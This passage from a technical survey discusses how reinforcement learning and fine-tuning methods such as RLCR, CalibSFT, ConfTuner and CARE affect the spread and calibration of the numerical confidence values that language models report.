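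Two later papers counted the individual values, and both found that the reports remain concentrated. Wang and colleagues found that the three most common values often made up 70% to 90% of reports after reinforcement learning. They also calculated the effective number of values, e^H, where H is the entropy in natural logarithms. A model that uses seven values equally often has an effective number of 7. RLCR had an effective number of 7.03 on kinds of questions not used in its training.

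*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same on maths problems. RLCR and three similar methods mostly gave high confidences to one decimal place, though the three similar methods occasionally used values such as 0.85 or 0.95. The paper's own method, CARE, gave a much broader range of confidences and had the best overall calibration and ranking of the methods that write a confidence.

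ConfTuner's loss has the same problem that Wang and colleagues identified in reinforcement learning. Its derivative for each number is proportional to the probability the model already gives that number, so training barely changes the probabilities of rare numbers.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains a model on examples whose target confidences are spread almost evenly over the scale. With CalibSFT, RLCR's effective number of values on unfamiliar questions rose from 7.03 to 72.83. There are only 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that reported only those could not exceed 21. If the reports are whole percentages, an effective number of 72.83 implies that at most about 58% of them are multiples of five. Calibration also improved, but this does not prove that the new digits carry information. A researcher could test that by rounding the trained model's reports to the nearest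 five and checking whether AUROC falls by more than rounding would lower it for a calibrated reporter.

A little evidence suggests that finer scales help after training. Li and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to report on a scale of 0 to 100 and another on a scale of 0 to 9. On HotpotQA, the 0 to 100 version had a higher AUROC (0.738 against 0.725) and a lower ECE (0.041 against 0.061). These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

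Training can also reduce a heap at the top of the scale. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, confidence ratings for correct answers no longer piled up at the highest digit, and most wrong answers received low ratings.

Successful training leaves less detail for the other methods to recover. A model that reached the minimum of ConfTuner's loss would put all its probability on one number, so weighting by token probabilities would give the same number. Averaging repeated reports from the RLCR model improved its Brier score only modestly, because its confidence in a given answer usually varied little. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes replacing the written number with a trained readout, which would avoid the preference for particular number tokens.
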